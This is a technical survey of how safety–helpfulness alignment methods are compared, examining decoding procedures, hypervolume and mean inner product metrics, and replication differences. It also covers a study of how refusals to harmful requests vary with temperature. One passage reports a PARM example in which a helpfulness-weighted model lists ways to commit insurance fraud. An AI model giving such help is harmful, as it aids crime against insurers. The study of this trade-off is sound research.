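# Comparing safety–helpfulness alignment methods independently of how text is generated

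## Models, generation procedures and the safety–helpfulness trade-off

Multi-objective alignment tries to make one language model serve several goals at once, most often safety and helpfulness. Alignment methods either train the model towards these goals or steer it as it generates text. Safety and helpfulness conflict on some requests. A model that answers everything in full will explain how to commit a crime, and a model that refuses whatever looks doubtful will turn away people with harmless questions. Researchers therefore compare methods by the trade-offs they reach, which they usually measure on text the models generate. The generation procedure also affects the scores, so a published gap between two methods may come from the methods, the generation procedures, or both.

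### From probabilities to text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it computes a number (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum turns them into probabilities for the next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of these next-token probabilities:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

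Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ everything before that token. The model's policy $\pi$ is its distribution over all possible responses.

Producing text from a policy requires a generation procedure to pick the tokens. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes this procedure as a function that takes a prompt, a model and settings such as a temperature or a number of samples, and returns a distribution over outputs. This distribution can differ a good deal from the policy's own.

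Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Greedy decoding always takes the first. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Tokens* that this can miss a likely sentence that begins with a less likely word. Temperature sampling draws at random after dividing the logits by a number $T$, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. The three probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at $T=0.5$, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at $T=2$. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p=0.8$, the third token drops out and the other two rise to about 0.67 and 0.33. The generation procedure also includes any cap on response length.

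Two further procedures need a reward model, a second model that gives responses numerical ratings and is usually trained on pairs of responses that people have ranked. Best-of-$n$ generates $n$ complete responses and returns the one with the highest rating. Reward-guided decoding uses the ratings during generation, either to change the next-token probabilities or to choose among partial responses. Ordinary reward models are trained only on complete responses and rate partial ones poorly. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by training a reward model that is built like a language model, so that it scores each candidate next token.

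Training and guidance often aim at the same target. The usual training objective rewards high ratings and subtracts a penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the original one. The policy that maximises this objective has a known form:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one", and $r$ is the reward. We can approach this distribution either by changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or during generation, with the weights unchanged. Both kinds of method approach the same distribution, so it makes sense to put them on one chart.

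### Preference vectors and Pareto fronts

Each objective has its own reward, and a preference vector specifies how much each reward counts. The vector is a list of non-negative weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ that sum to one. The standard way to use it is the weighted-sum objective, $\sum_i \alpha_i r_i(x,y)$.

In *PARM*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give the example request "I need to learn how to do insurance fraud without getting caught." With all the weight on helpfulness, their system lists ways to commit fraud, such as inflating a claim or inventing an identity. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declines and suggests legal ways to save on insurance. At equal weights, it first offers to reduce the risk of getting caught, then recommends accurate claims, valid documents and legal advice. Lin and colleagues count this answer as both helpful and harmless, though a stricter grader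 might object to the opening offer.

A sweep over preference vectors produces a set of outcomes, with one pair of scores for each vector. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, define the Pareto front of such a set as the solutions that no alternative can improve on one reward without giving up some of another. Suppose four invented outcomes have helpfulness and safety scores of (9, 2), (2, 9), (5, 5) and (4, 4). The first three are on the front, but (4, 4) is not, because (5, 5) is better on both counts. Yet no preference vector would select (5, 5) by weighted sum, since it scores 5 and one of the two extremes always scores at least 5.5. Weighted sums find only the parts of a front that bulge outward, so they can miss a balanced outcome where the front curves inward.

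The weights also do not by themselves determine how much each reward influences the ranking. Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Swiss-Knife* that, when a method ranks candidates by a weighted sum of raw rewards, each reward's influence is proportional to its weight times the spread of its scores across those candidates. If safety scores vary three times as much as helpfulness scores, a fifty-fifty preference vector acts like a three-to-one preference for safety. They therefore standardise each reward within the batch of candidates. Without a step like this, two methods run at equal weights may target different trade-offs.

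### Where a method sets the trade-off

The most useful way to sort methods for comparison is by where the preference vector takes effect: in the model's weights, the next-token probabilities, or the choice among finished responses.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning changes the model's weights by training on a weighted sum of rewards, so each new preference vector requires a new training run. Preference training for several objectives does the same with ranked pairs of responses. Rewarded soups need only one training run per reward. The models all start from the same point, and their weights are then averaged, $\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i$, with the preference vector as the natural choice for $\lambda$. The method relies on the averaged model scoring at least as well on each reward as the average of the separate models' scores. Rame and colleagues found that it usually does in summarisation,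 question answering and assistant tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model, but this is not guaranteed in general. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, prove that under the usual KL penalty, averaging may be unable to produce the best policy.

The method that Shi and colleagues propose instead, multi-objective decoding or MOD, acts on the next-token probabilities. It also starts from one trained model per objective but runs all of them side by side and multiplies their predictions:

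$$\tilde\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\propto\prod_i \pi_i(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{\alpha_i}$$

The original model drops out of this formula because the weights sum to one. GenARM keeps the original model frozen, trains only reward models, and multiplies their predictions $\pi_r^{(i)}$ into its own:

$$\tilde\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\prod_i \pi_r^{(i)}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{\alpha_i/\beta}$$

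PARM replaces the separate reward models with a single one that takes the preference vector as an input, and *UniARM* (2026) continues that line.

In an invented example, a model trained for helpfulness gives "can" a probability of 0.8 and "should" 0.2 after the word "You", while a model trained for harmlessness gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With equal weights, the product gives "can" 0.4 and "should" 0.6. Sampling then picks "can" 40% of the time, and this share changes gradually with the weights. Greedy decoding always picks "should" until the weight on helpfulness passes about 0.61, after which it always picks "can". The same method with the same preference vectors can therefore trace two differently shaped trade-off curves, depending only on how the token is picked.

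These products are approximations because combining the models' probabilities for whole responses would require a sum over every possible response. The methods instead combine and rescale the probabilities one token at a time. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) explains that changes to the token-level distributions therefore shape the policy over whole responses indirectly. Shi and colleagues list the resulting loss of quality as a limitation of their method.

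Best-of-n sampling generates $n$ responses from the base model and selects the one with the highest weighted sum of rewards, without changing the model's weights or next-token probabilities. *REAR* (2026), for example, splits the reward into a part about the question and a part about the user's stated preference, then recombines them into a score for choosing among candidates.

The table sets out what each method needs for $k$ objectives.

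| Method | Where the trade-off is set | Trained beforehand | Run during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective reinforcement learning | Weights | One model per preference vector | One model |
| Rewarded soups | Weights | $k$ models | One averaged model |
| MOD | Next-token probabilities | $k$ models | $k$ models |
| GenARM | Next-token probabilities | $k$ reward models | Base model and $k$ reward models |
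| PARM | Next-token probabilities | One reward model | Base model and one reward model |
| Best-of-n | Finished responses | $k$ reward models | Base model $n$ times, then the reward models |

Other authors classify these methods differently. Karmakar and colleagues group rewarded soups with MOD because both mix several models. *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between control through the prompt, through merged weights and through decoding. Here, rewarded soups count as trained models, because averaging the weights produces a single ordinary model that can be used with any generation procedure. Models trained to use the preference vector in their prompt count as trained models for the same reason.

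Some methods fit more than one category. Xie and colleagues build the base model by averaging model weights, then also guide its decoding. The robust decoding algorithm in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) draws several candidate blocks of text, keeps the best and continues from it. It steers token by token if each block is one token long, and becomes a form of best-of-n if each block is as long as a response. It also computes its own objective weights, using those under which the text does worst, instead of taking them from the user. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that adding guided decoding to a multi-objective trained model widened the range of trade-offs it could reach. Guided decoding produced most of the gain in mathematical accuracy, while training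 alone had already produced much of the gain in helpfulness and honesty.

Researchers do compare across these lines. The baselines in *LLMdoctor* (2026) include rewarded soups, multi-objective reinforcement learning, MOD and a multi-objective version of GenARM.

### What a score depends on

Building on the definition that Welleck and colleagues give of a generator, one can write a score with its four inputs in view:

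$$S(m,g,D,J)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim g(\cdot\mid x;\,\pi_m)}\big[J(x,y)\big]$$

Here $m$ is the alignment method, including its preference vector; $g$ is the generation procedure with all its settings; $D$ is the set of prompts; and $J$ is the scorer, which may be a reward model, a human or another language model. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, taken over prompts and over responses. If $J$ consists of a safety scorer and a helpfulness scorer, $S$ is a point on the trade-off chart. If $J$ records whether a judge prefers the response to another model's response, $S$ is a win rate.

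A fair comparison of methods $m_1$ and $m_2$ uses the same $g$, $D$ and $J$ for both, but the difference $S(m_1,g,D,J)-S(m_2,g,D,J)$ may still change with $g$. Statisticians call this an interaction. Where there is one, any claim that one method is better needs to specify the generation procedure.

The notation works as written for methods that set the safety–helpfulness trade-off in the weights, because training produces a policy $\pi_m$ that one can then run greedily, at any temperature, or inside best-of-n. For the other methods, $m$ and $g$ overlap, and how they overlap depends on the method.

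Shi and colleagues decode MOD greedily, and their optimality theorem concerns the single best response. They state that the method "does not yield a sampling policy", so they could not measure its KL divergence directly. An experimenter could rescale the products and sample from them, much as GenARM does, but neither the theorem nor the published scores cover that variant of MOD.

In GenARM and PARM the overlap is a matter of algebra. Suppose an experimenter sets a temperature $T$ on the base model only, before multiplying in a reward model with exponent $\alpha/\beta$. Then

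$$\pi_{\text{base}}^{1/T}\,\pi_r^{\alpha/\beta}=\big(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\pi_r^{\alpha T/\beta}\big)^{1/T}$$

so the guidance is in effect $T$ times as strong as the stated setting. Applying the temperature after the multiplication leaves the balance between base model and reward alone. A report that gives "temperature 0.7" without saying where it enters has left the strength of the alignment open.

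Sweeping the preference can also change the guidance strength. In their safety experiment, Xu and colleagues kept the helpfulness coefficient plus 0.2 times the harmlessness coefficient equal to one. The sum of the two coefficients therefore grows from 1 at the helpful end of the curve to 5 at the harmless end. This weighting may be reasonable, since the two rewards need not be on the same scale, but it means that moving along the curve changes both the preference and the total guidance strength.

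Best-of-$n$ is the clearest case of an alignment method that cannot be separated from its generation procedure. Under greedy decoding, all $n$ responses are identical, so choosing among them with a reward model has no effect. The same is true when $n=1$. Requiring every method to use greedy decoding would therefore remove the alignment that best-of-$n$ provides. Some settings can still vary, such as the temperature used to sample the candidates, but replacing the whole procedure would mean no longer using the method.

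### Three meanings of "independent of generation"

The generation procedure cannot always be held constant or removed, so the claim that a comparison does not depend on it must be defined more precisely. It can have three meanings, each of which applies to a different question.

A study may claim that its conclusion holds across several generation procedures, for example that $m_1$ beats $m_2$ under greedy decoding, at a range of temperatures and under top-p sampling. A crossed design tests this by running every method under every procedure that can be applied to it. The conclusion then covers the procedures tested and extends to others only by extrapolation. Methods with a built-in procedure leave some combinations untested.

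The claim may instead be that the methods are matched on KL divergence from the original model or on compute, with each keeping the procedure it was designed for. The compute they need can differ widely. On one graphics processor, Xu and colleagues generated 128 tokens in 7.28 seconds with GenARM and in 130.53 seconds with Transfer-Q, a guided method that tries out a continuation for each of ten candidate tokens. Best-of-16 needs sixteen full responses from the base model, and a trained model given the same sixteen attempts and the same reward model might well overtake it. Matching on divergence is difficult for MOD as published, because there is no direct measurement of its divergence.

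The last sense removes generation. The experimenter takes existing responses, such as a refusal and a compliant answer to the same dangerous request, and computes the probability each policy assigns to them, with no temperature or length limit involved. This is straightforward for a trained model, and feasible for a next-token product once the experimenter fixes the guidance strength and rescales the probabilities at every token. For best-of-n, the probability is not readily available because it depends on how the response ranks against everything else the base model might have written. These probabilities also describe the policy rather than the text a user receives, since a model may assign a higher probability to the refusal than to the compliant answer and still, when generating freely, write a third response that is worse than either.

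## How trade-off curves are scored and what published comparisons hold fixed

To rank methods by their trade-off curves, researchers usually reduce each curve to two numbers, hypervolume and mean inner product. Both depend on choices unrelated to alignment. Papers often omit those choices and much of the generation procedure, so the same baseline can score quite differently from one paper to the next.

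### Hypervolume and its reference point

With two objectives, hypervolume is the area that a set of outcomes covers, measured from a reference point $z$ that the experimenter picks. With three objectives it is a volume. For rewards where higher is better, the hypervolume of a set $S$ is

$$\mathrm{HV}_z(S)=\Lambda\big(\{p:\ z\le p\le q\ \text{for some}\ q\in S\}\big)$$

where $\Lambda$ stands for area or volume and the inequalities must hold on every objective. Lin and colleagues print the inequalities the other way round, as for quantities one wants to minimise, but the idea is the same.

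Each outcome contributes a rectangle with one corner at the outcome and the opposite corner at the reference point, and overlapping areas count once. In an invented example, front A is the single point (3, 3) and front B consists of (5, 1) and (1, 5). With the reference point at (0, 0), A covers an area of 3 × 3 = 9. B covers two rectangles of area 5 that overlap in a square of area 1, so its total is also 5 + 5 − 1 = 9.

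With the reference point at (1, 1), A covers 4 and B covers nothing, because each of B's rectangles shrinks to a line. With it at (−1, −1), A covers 16 and B covers 12 + 12 − 4 = 20. Either front can win, or the two can tie, depending on the reference point. Moving that point further from the outcomes favours fronts with good extremes over balanced ones.

The percentage lead also changes with the reference point. With the reference point at (−c, −c), B leads A by 4c, which is 25% at c = 1, 33% at c = 3 and under 4% at c = 100. A claim that one method has "14% more hypervolume" therefore means little without the reference point.

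If for every outcome of method B some outcome of method A is at least as good on both objectives, A scores at least as high as B from any reference point. When the fronts cross, the choice of reference point can change which method scores higher, and this is also when people most want a single score to decide between them.

It is safer to fix the reference point in advance and state it than to use the worst score observed on each axis. In the example, the worst scores give (1, 1), and B scores zero because its own extreme outcomes determined the reference point. Under that rule, adding a method can also change the other methods' scores. It is also safer to publish the outcomes, so that readers can recompute the area from a different point.

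### Mean inner product

Hypervolume ignores which preference vector produced which outcome. A method that gave its safest answers when asked for maximum helpfulness, and the reverse, would score the same as one that followed its instructions. Mean inner product, or MIP, covers this gap:

$$\mathrm{MIP}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i^{\top}q_i$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the $i$-th preference vector, $q_i$ is the pair of rewards the method obtained under it, and $N$ is the number of preference vectors. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). A method that obtains (3, 3) under every vector has an MIP of 3. A method that obtains (5, 1) under the first vector, (1, 5) under the last and either pair under the middle one has an MIP of about 4.33. Swapping its first and last results lowers the MIP to about 1.67 but doesn't change the hypervolume.

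MIP averages over all outcomes, while hypervolume counts only those on the front. Adding preference vectors can therefore raise hypervolume but never lower it.

MIP and hypervolume are also sensitive to different changes in the rewards. Adding a constant to one reward shifts every method's MIP by the same amount if the methods share their preference vectors, so the ranking stays the same. Multiplying one reward by a positive constant can change the MIP ranking. This doesn't affect the hypervolume ranking if the reference point is rescaled too, but adding a constant to a reward without moving the reference point can change it.

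Differences in scale between the reward models are a concern in this literature. In one *UniARM* example, a user asks how to vandalise a classroom. Shifting from all the weight on helpfulness to 80% on harmlessness changes the reply's helpfulness score from 14.38 to 1.56, a drop of about 13 points, and its harmlessness score from −44.25 to 17.00, a rise of about 61. If other prompts behave similarly, an MIP computed on raw rewards mostly reflects harmlessness.

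### PARM's safety experiment

The 2025 experiment by Lin and colleagues has become a template for later work. They used PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and divided it into 8,000 training, 500 validation and 1,500 test examples. People wrote the prompts to draw out harmful answers, a practice called red-teaming. The base model was Alpaca-7B, which has 7 billion parameters.

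Each method generated responses to the test prompts at 11 preference vectors, from all harmlessness to all helpfulness in steps of 0.1. Two public reward models, one per objective, scored the responses. Lin and colleagues set β to 1, so the guidance strength, 1/β, was also 1, and they capped responses at 1,024 tokens for all methods.

PARM and GenARM guided the frozen Alpaca-7B. For rewarded soups and multi-objective decoding (MOD), Lin and colleagues first trained two copies of Alpaca-7B, one per objective, with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on ranked pairs of responses without a separate reward model.

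The table gives their results beside those from two 2026 papers that reran the baselines, *UniARM* and *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*. The second paper's method, CAGE, treats each objective as a party that offers the model incentives for choosing particular tokens.

| Method | HV, Lin and colleagues | MIP | HV, *UniARM* | MIP | HV, *Common-agency Games* | MIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
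| Rewarded soups | 69.79 | 1.40 | 68.54 | 1.61 | – | – |
| MOD | 89.96 | 2.15 | 88.73 | 2.36 | 114.05 | 0.513 |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 0.80 | 97.68 | 1.78 | 110.66 | 0.506 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 2.59 | 108.95 | 2.75 | 102.64 | 0.502 |
| UniARM | – | – | 129.16 | 3.58 | – | – |
| CAGE | – | – | – | – | 261.26 | 0.795 |

In the original experiment, PARM led on both measures, while GenARM came second on hypervolume and last on MIP. Lin and colleagues attribute GenARM's result to its separately trained reward models, which can conflict when combined and pull the output away from the requested preference. They also report that its outcomes cluster and leave gaps along the front. This is consistent with GenARM's different rankings on the two measures, since a few good outcomes are enough for a fairly high hypervolume, while MIP also includes all the outcomes that missed their target. When Lin and colleagues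 used the same reward models to guide the larger Alpaca-65B, GenARM again came second on hypervolume (114.76, against 121.73 for PARM) and last on MIP (1.81, against 3.46).

PARM's reward model was trained on two passes through the data, and the baselines' models on one. An ablation in the same paper suggests that the extra pass accounts for little of the gap. Lin and colleagues replaced the component that feeds the preference vector into PARM's reward model with an older design of similar size, SVD-LoRA. Hypervolume fell to 101.81 and MIP to 1.62. If both versions had two passes, as the description implies, most of PARM's 14-point lead over GenARM in hypervolume comes from that component. This comparison is also better controlled than the one with rewarded soups, because both versions guide the same frozen model through the same formula.

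Lin and colleagues do not say whether they decoded greedily or sampled, and they report no temperature, random seeds or error bars, although a hypervolume computed from sampled text is a noisy estimate. They define the reference point as a symbol but never give its value, so a reader who has only the paper cannot reproduce the hypervolumes, even from the plotted points. Their public code may supply some of these details.

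Generation time also differed between methods. Lin and colleagues measured it on another task, a helpful-assistant test with three objectives, in which 1.1-billion-parameter models guided a 7-billion-parameter one. Producing 512 tokens took 38.96 seconds with PARM, 48.39 with GenARM and 58.98 with a version of MOD that guides a frozen model. GenARM took only 24% longer than PARM despite running three reward models instead of one, presumably because the large base model accounted for most of the computation in both cases.

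In the safety task, the reward models are as big as the base model, so the gap should be wider. The timings in *Common-agency Games* support this. PARM took 14.3 seconds per prompt and GenARM took 22.3, which is 56% longer. CAGE took 67.0 seconds.

### What a shared guidance setting holds fixed

Setting β to 1 for every method affects only some of them, because the formulas for rewarded soups and MOD do not contain this β. The strength with which those two methods pursue their objectives is set during training, by a DPO coefficient that limits how far each model moves from its starting point. Papers also call this coefficient β, and changing it requires retraining. With GenARM and PARM, an experimenter can change the strength at generation time without retraining, so 1 is one of many values the comparison could have used.

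That value may not have suited GenARM, whose harmlessness coefficient reached 5 in the safety experiment by Xu and colleagues. Lin and colleagues made the two coefficients sum to 1, so the harmlessness coefficient could never exceed 1, a fifth of that maximum. A sweep this narrow could produce clustered outcomes and a low MIP even if the reward models didn't conflict. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation against the one Lin and colleagues give.

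The shared setting also affects the randomness of sampling differently across methods. GenARM and PARM multiply the base model's probabilities by those of reward models that start out as copies of Alpaca-7B. If training had changed nothing, the product at β = 1 would be Alpaca's own distribution squared and rescaled, which is equivalent to sampling from Alpaca at a temperature of 0.5. Rewarded soups and MOD would leave Alpaca's probabilities unchanged, because their exponents sum to one.

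Trained reward models are no longer copies of Alpaca, so halving the temperature only roughly approximates their effect in practice. Still, if Lin and colleagues sampled their responses, the guided methods probably drew from sharper distributions than the trained ones, even at the same nominal temperature. If they decoded greedily, squaring the probabilities would have made no difference, because it doesn't change which token is most likely.

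### The same baselines measured again

The 2026 papers reuse the dataset and Alpaca-7B from this experiment but change other settings. The fourth column in the next table covers *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026), whose method is MI-EPO. Its main text refers readers to appendices for the evaluation procedure.

| Setting | PARM | UniARM | CAGE | MI-EPO |
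|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Preference vectors | 11 | 11 | 8 in the main figure | Not in the main text |
| Length limit (tokens) | 1,024 | 512 | 512 | Not in the main text |
| Choice of token | Not stated | Not stated | Greedy | Not in the main text |
| Reference point | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not in the main text |

*UniARM* comes closest to a replication. It keeps the baselines' training settings, describes each baseline correctly, and halves the length limit. The four hypervolumes are 1% to 4% lower, in the same order. MIP rises by about 0.2 for rewarded soups, MOD and PARM, which the shorter limit might explain.

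GenARM's MIP is the exception, rising from 0.80 to 1.78. This moves GenARM out of last place and puts rewarded soups there instead. PARM's advantage over GenARM on this measure shrinks from 224% to about 54%. The change in length limit is unlikely to explain this alone, since it barely affected the other methods. At 65 billion parameters, the two papers' results for GenARM are much closer (1.81 and 1.99), so the original 0.80 looks like the outlier. It could be due to an unlucky training run or random sampling, but there is no way to tell without repeated runs.

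In *Common-agency Games*, the order of the three shared baselines reverses. MOD has the highest hypervolume and PARM the lowest, and their MIPs are within about 2% of each other. Greedy decoding may be the cause, because it removes any benefit that GenARM and PARM got from sharper sampling. The length limit is probably not the cause, since *UniARM* used the same limit and kept the original order.

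The training also changed. The MOD models in this comparison use adapters (the small sets of added weights that training adjusts) of rank 64 instead of 8, and a DPO coefficient of 0.1 instead of 0.01. GenARM's adapters are half their previous size. The description of PARM's decoding includes β but doesn't give its value. Because so much changed at once, the reversal is not evidence about decoding in particular, but it does show that the ranking of these methods depends on the setup.

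*Common-agency Games* also misdescribes two of its baselines. The main text states that MOD combines its models "in parameter space", which is what rewarded soups does. The appendix correctly gives a weighted sum of logits, and its formula is specific enough that the scores probably do belong to MOD. The paper also gives PARM a separate adapter branch for each objective, whereas Lin and colleagues use one branch that all preferences share and one that depends on the preference vector. The experiments reportedly used the official code for all three baselines, so these may be errors of writing only.

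CAGE's lead over the baselines is large, but smaller than the paper's text claims. The text reports improvements of more than 200% in hypervolume and more than 150% in MIP, but the scores in the paper's table give improvements of 129% to 155% in hypervolume and 55% to 58% in MIP. The percentages in the text seem to be CAGE's score as a share of the baselines' scores, not the increase over them.

Another odd result suggests that the choice of preference vectors may matter a lot. By default, CAGE considers only the 50 most likely tokens at each step, and its hypervolume is 261.26. In an appendix that varies this number, the hypervolume is 329.37 with 20 tokens and 327.94 with 100. It would be strange for 50 to be so much worse than both. CAGE+, a variant that reuses PARM's reward model, shows the same dip, with 176.60 at 50 tokens compared with 271.71 at 20 and 254.82 at 100.

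A likelier explanation is that the appendix used different preference vectors. Its vectors cover the whole range in steps of 0.2, which should include the two extremes, while the main figure covers only helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.8. Extreme outcomes can add a lot of area. If this is the reason, changing the preference vectors moved CAGE+'s score by more than the 74 points that separate it from PARM in the main comparison.

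The unstated reference points make it hard to compare scores between papers. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter base model with the 65-billion one raised PARM's hypervolume by 7% in the experiment by Lin and colleagues and by 116% in *Common-agency Games*. Different decoding may have contributed to the gap, and so may a different reference point, because percentage gains depend heavily on it.

The helpful-assistant task shows a similar mismatch. Both papers used a 1.1-billion-parameter GenARM to guide the same 7-billion-parameter chat model, but report hypervolumes of 44.38 and 7.17. CAGE beats GenARM by about 1% on that task, far less than its lead in the safety test.

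MI-EPO trains a single policy to use the preference vector in its prompt. Its evaluation shares only one baseline with the earlier safety comparisons, rewarded soups, which scores 1.19 for hypervolume and 0.43 for MIP. *UniARM*, which has several of the same authors, reports 68.54 and 1.61 for rewarded soups with the same dataset and base model. Most of the difference probably comes from scaling, because the MI-EPO evaluation uses normalised rewards. The normalised rewards evidently aren't confined to the range from 0 to 1, since a weighted average of such numbers could not exceed 1, and MI-EPO's own MIP is 1.01.

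Of the paper's comparisons, the one between MI-EPO and MO-ODPO is the easiest to interpret. MO-ODPO is an earlier method that also puts the preference vector in the prompt, and MI-EPO reduces to it when one term of the training loss has a weight of zero. Both methods produce ordinary policies, so neither is tied to a particular generation procedure. Hypervolume rises from 1.54 with MO-ODPO to 2.70 with MI-EPO, a 75% increase (the paper's text gives 68.8%), and MIP rises from 0.82 to 1.01.

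Xie and colleagues also report how much the rewards vary when the preference vector is fixed, which they call conditional reward dispersion. It is the determinant of the rewards' covariance matrix, averaged over preference vectors. The dispersion is 0.62 with MO-ODPO and 0.29 with MI-EPO, and they interpret the lower value as steadier control over the output. Some of the variation may come from differences between prompts, and some from random sampling, which greedy decoding would remove for both methods.

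## How generation settings change safety and helpfulness scores

Greedy decoding removes random variation from a score but also changes what the score measures. A score from sampled text reflects how often a model responds well, while a greedy score reflects whether one particular response is good. The two scores can therefore rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### A worked reversal

Suppose each prompt has only two possible responses, one good and one bad. Model A gives the good one with probability 0.6 on every prompt. Model B gives it with probability 1 on half the prompts and 0.3 on the rest.

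Suppose model A has a 0.6 chance of giving a good response to each prompt, while model B always gives a good response to half the prompts and has a 0.3 chance on the rest. With one sample per prompt, A scores 0.60 and B scores (1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65. If each model gives its most likely response, A scores 1 and B scores 0.5. Best-of-4 with a perfect selector fails only when all four samples are bad, so A scores 1 − 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.97 and B scores (1 + 1 − 0.7⁴)/2 ≈ 0.88.

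| How the score arises | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One sample, temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| One sample, temperature 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Most likely response | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Best-of-4, perfect selector | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| All of five samples good, temperature 1 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

With one sample per prompt, B scores better at temperature 1, but A scores better below about 0.78. The last row uses a rule from some safety evaluations that counts a prompt as failed if any response to it is bad.

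Under each method, a prompt has some probability $p$ of getting a good response at temperature 1. The one-sample score at that temperature is the average of $p$, and the most-likely-response score is the share of prompts with $p$ above 0.5. The best-of-$n$ score is the average of $1-(1-p)^n$, and the score in the last row is the average of $p^5$. None of these scores falls when $p$ rises. So if A had at least as large a share of prompts as B above every threshold of $p$, A would score at least as high as B on every row. Neither method meets this condition, because A has more prompts above 0.5 and B has more above 0.6.

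Real models can write many different responses, and changing the temperature shifts probability among all of them, so the condition can't be used to draw conclusions about temperatures the experimenter did not sample at. It is still a useful check at a fixed temperature, but it requires several samples per prompt, and most comparisons have only one.

### How often refusals change

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how responses to 876 harmful requests from two standard benchmarks vary with random seed and temperature. Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A language-model judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

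Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across their 20 responses. The next table shows this flip rate separately for each temperature, so that only the seed varies.

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
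| 1.0 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Raising the temperature makes flips more common, but the rate of increase differs by model. Llama is among the steadiest models at temperature 0 but the least steady at 1, though Qwen 2.5 is almost as unsteady there. Qwen 3 is the least steady at 0 and hardly changes above 0.3. Anyone claiming that one of these models refuses more consistently than another therefore needs to specify the temperature.

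Many flips are between a refusal and a partial answer. Averaged over the four models, the flip rate across all 20 responses is 24.9%. It falls to 11.4% if partial answers count as refusals, and to 17.8% if they count as compliance. The type of request affects the flip rate even more. Larsen calls a request unstable when fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agree. Of the requests for copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A benchmark with few copyright requests would probably show fewer flips.

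Average safety did not fall as flips increased. Full compliance was rarest at temperature 1, at 3.0% of responses, compared with an average of about 6% across all temperatures, inferred from the study's other tables. Larsen suggests that high-temperature text may be too incoherent to help with the request, but did not test this. If this is right, the apparent gain in safety would come with a loss of helpfulness on ordinary requests, which the study did not include.

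### Samples needed and noise from the judge

Larsen also tested how well a few Llama 3.1 8B responses predict the majority label of a larger set, this time with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. The larger set is all 20 responses in the "pooled" column and the five responses at one temperature in each of the other columns.

| Responses drawn | Pooled | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
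| 1 | 92.5% | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 97.8% | – | – | – | – |
| 20 | 100% | – | – | – | – |

Larsen recommends one response under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones and ten when pooling across temperatures. These numbers are probably a little too low, because the responses drawn are part of the set they are used to predict. That overlap is also why each column ends at exactly 100%. The pooled majority is an odd target because it mixes four temperatures and doesn't describe the model's behaviour at any one of them.

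The 98.7% at temperature 0 means that greedy decoding nearly always repeats its own label, not that a greedy response predicts what the same model does at temperature 1.

Even greedy decoding did not reliably produce the same text each time. Llama gave exactly the same text under all five seeds for 73.4% of requests, while Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. Larsen attributes the differences to rounding in the graphics processors' arithmetic.

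When a request's greedy responses are identical, any change of label must come from the judge. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1. It gave mixed labels to 1 of the 643 requests with identical responses for Llama and 9 of the 154 for Qwen 2.5, so at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 are judge noise. If the judge were as inconsistent on all 876 requests as on those 154, it alone would produce about 51 flips, but the rate may differ on the other requests.

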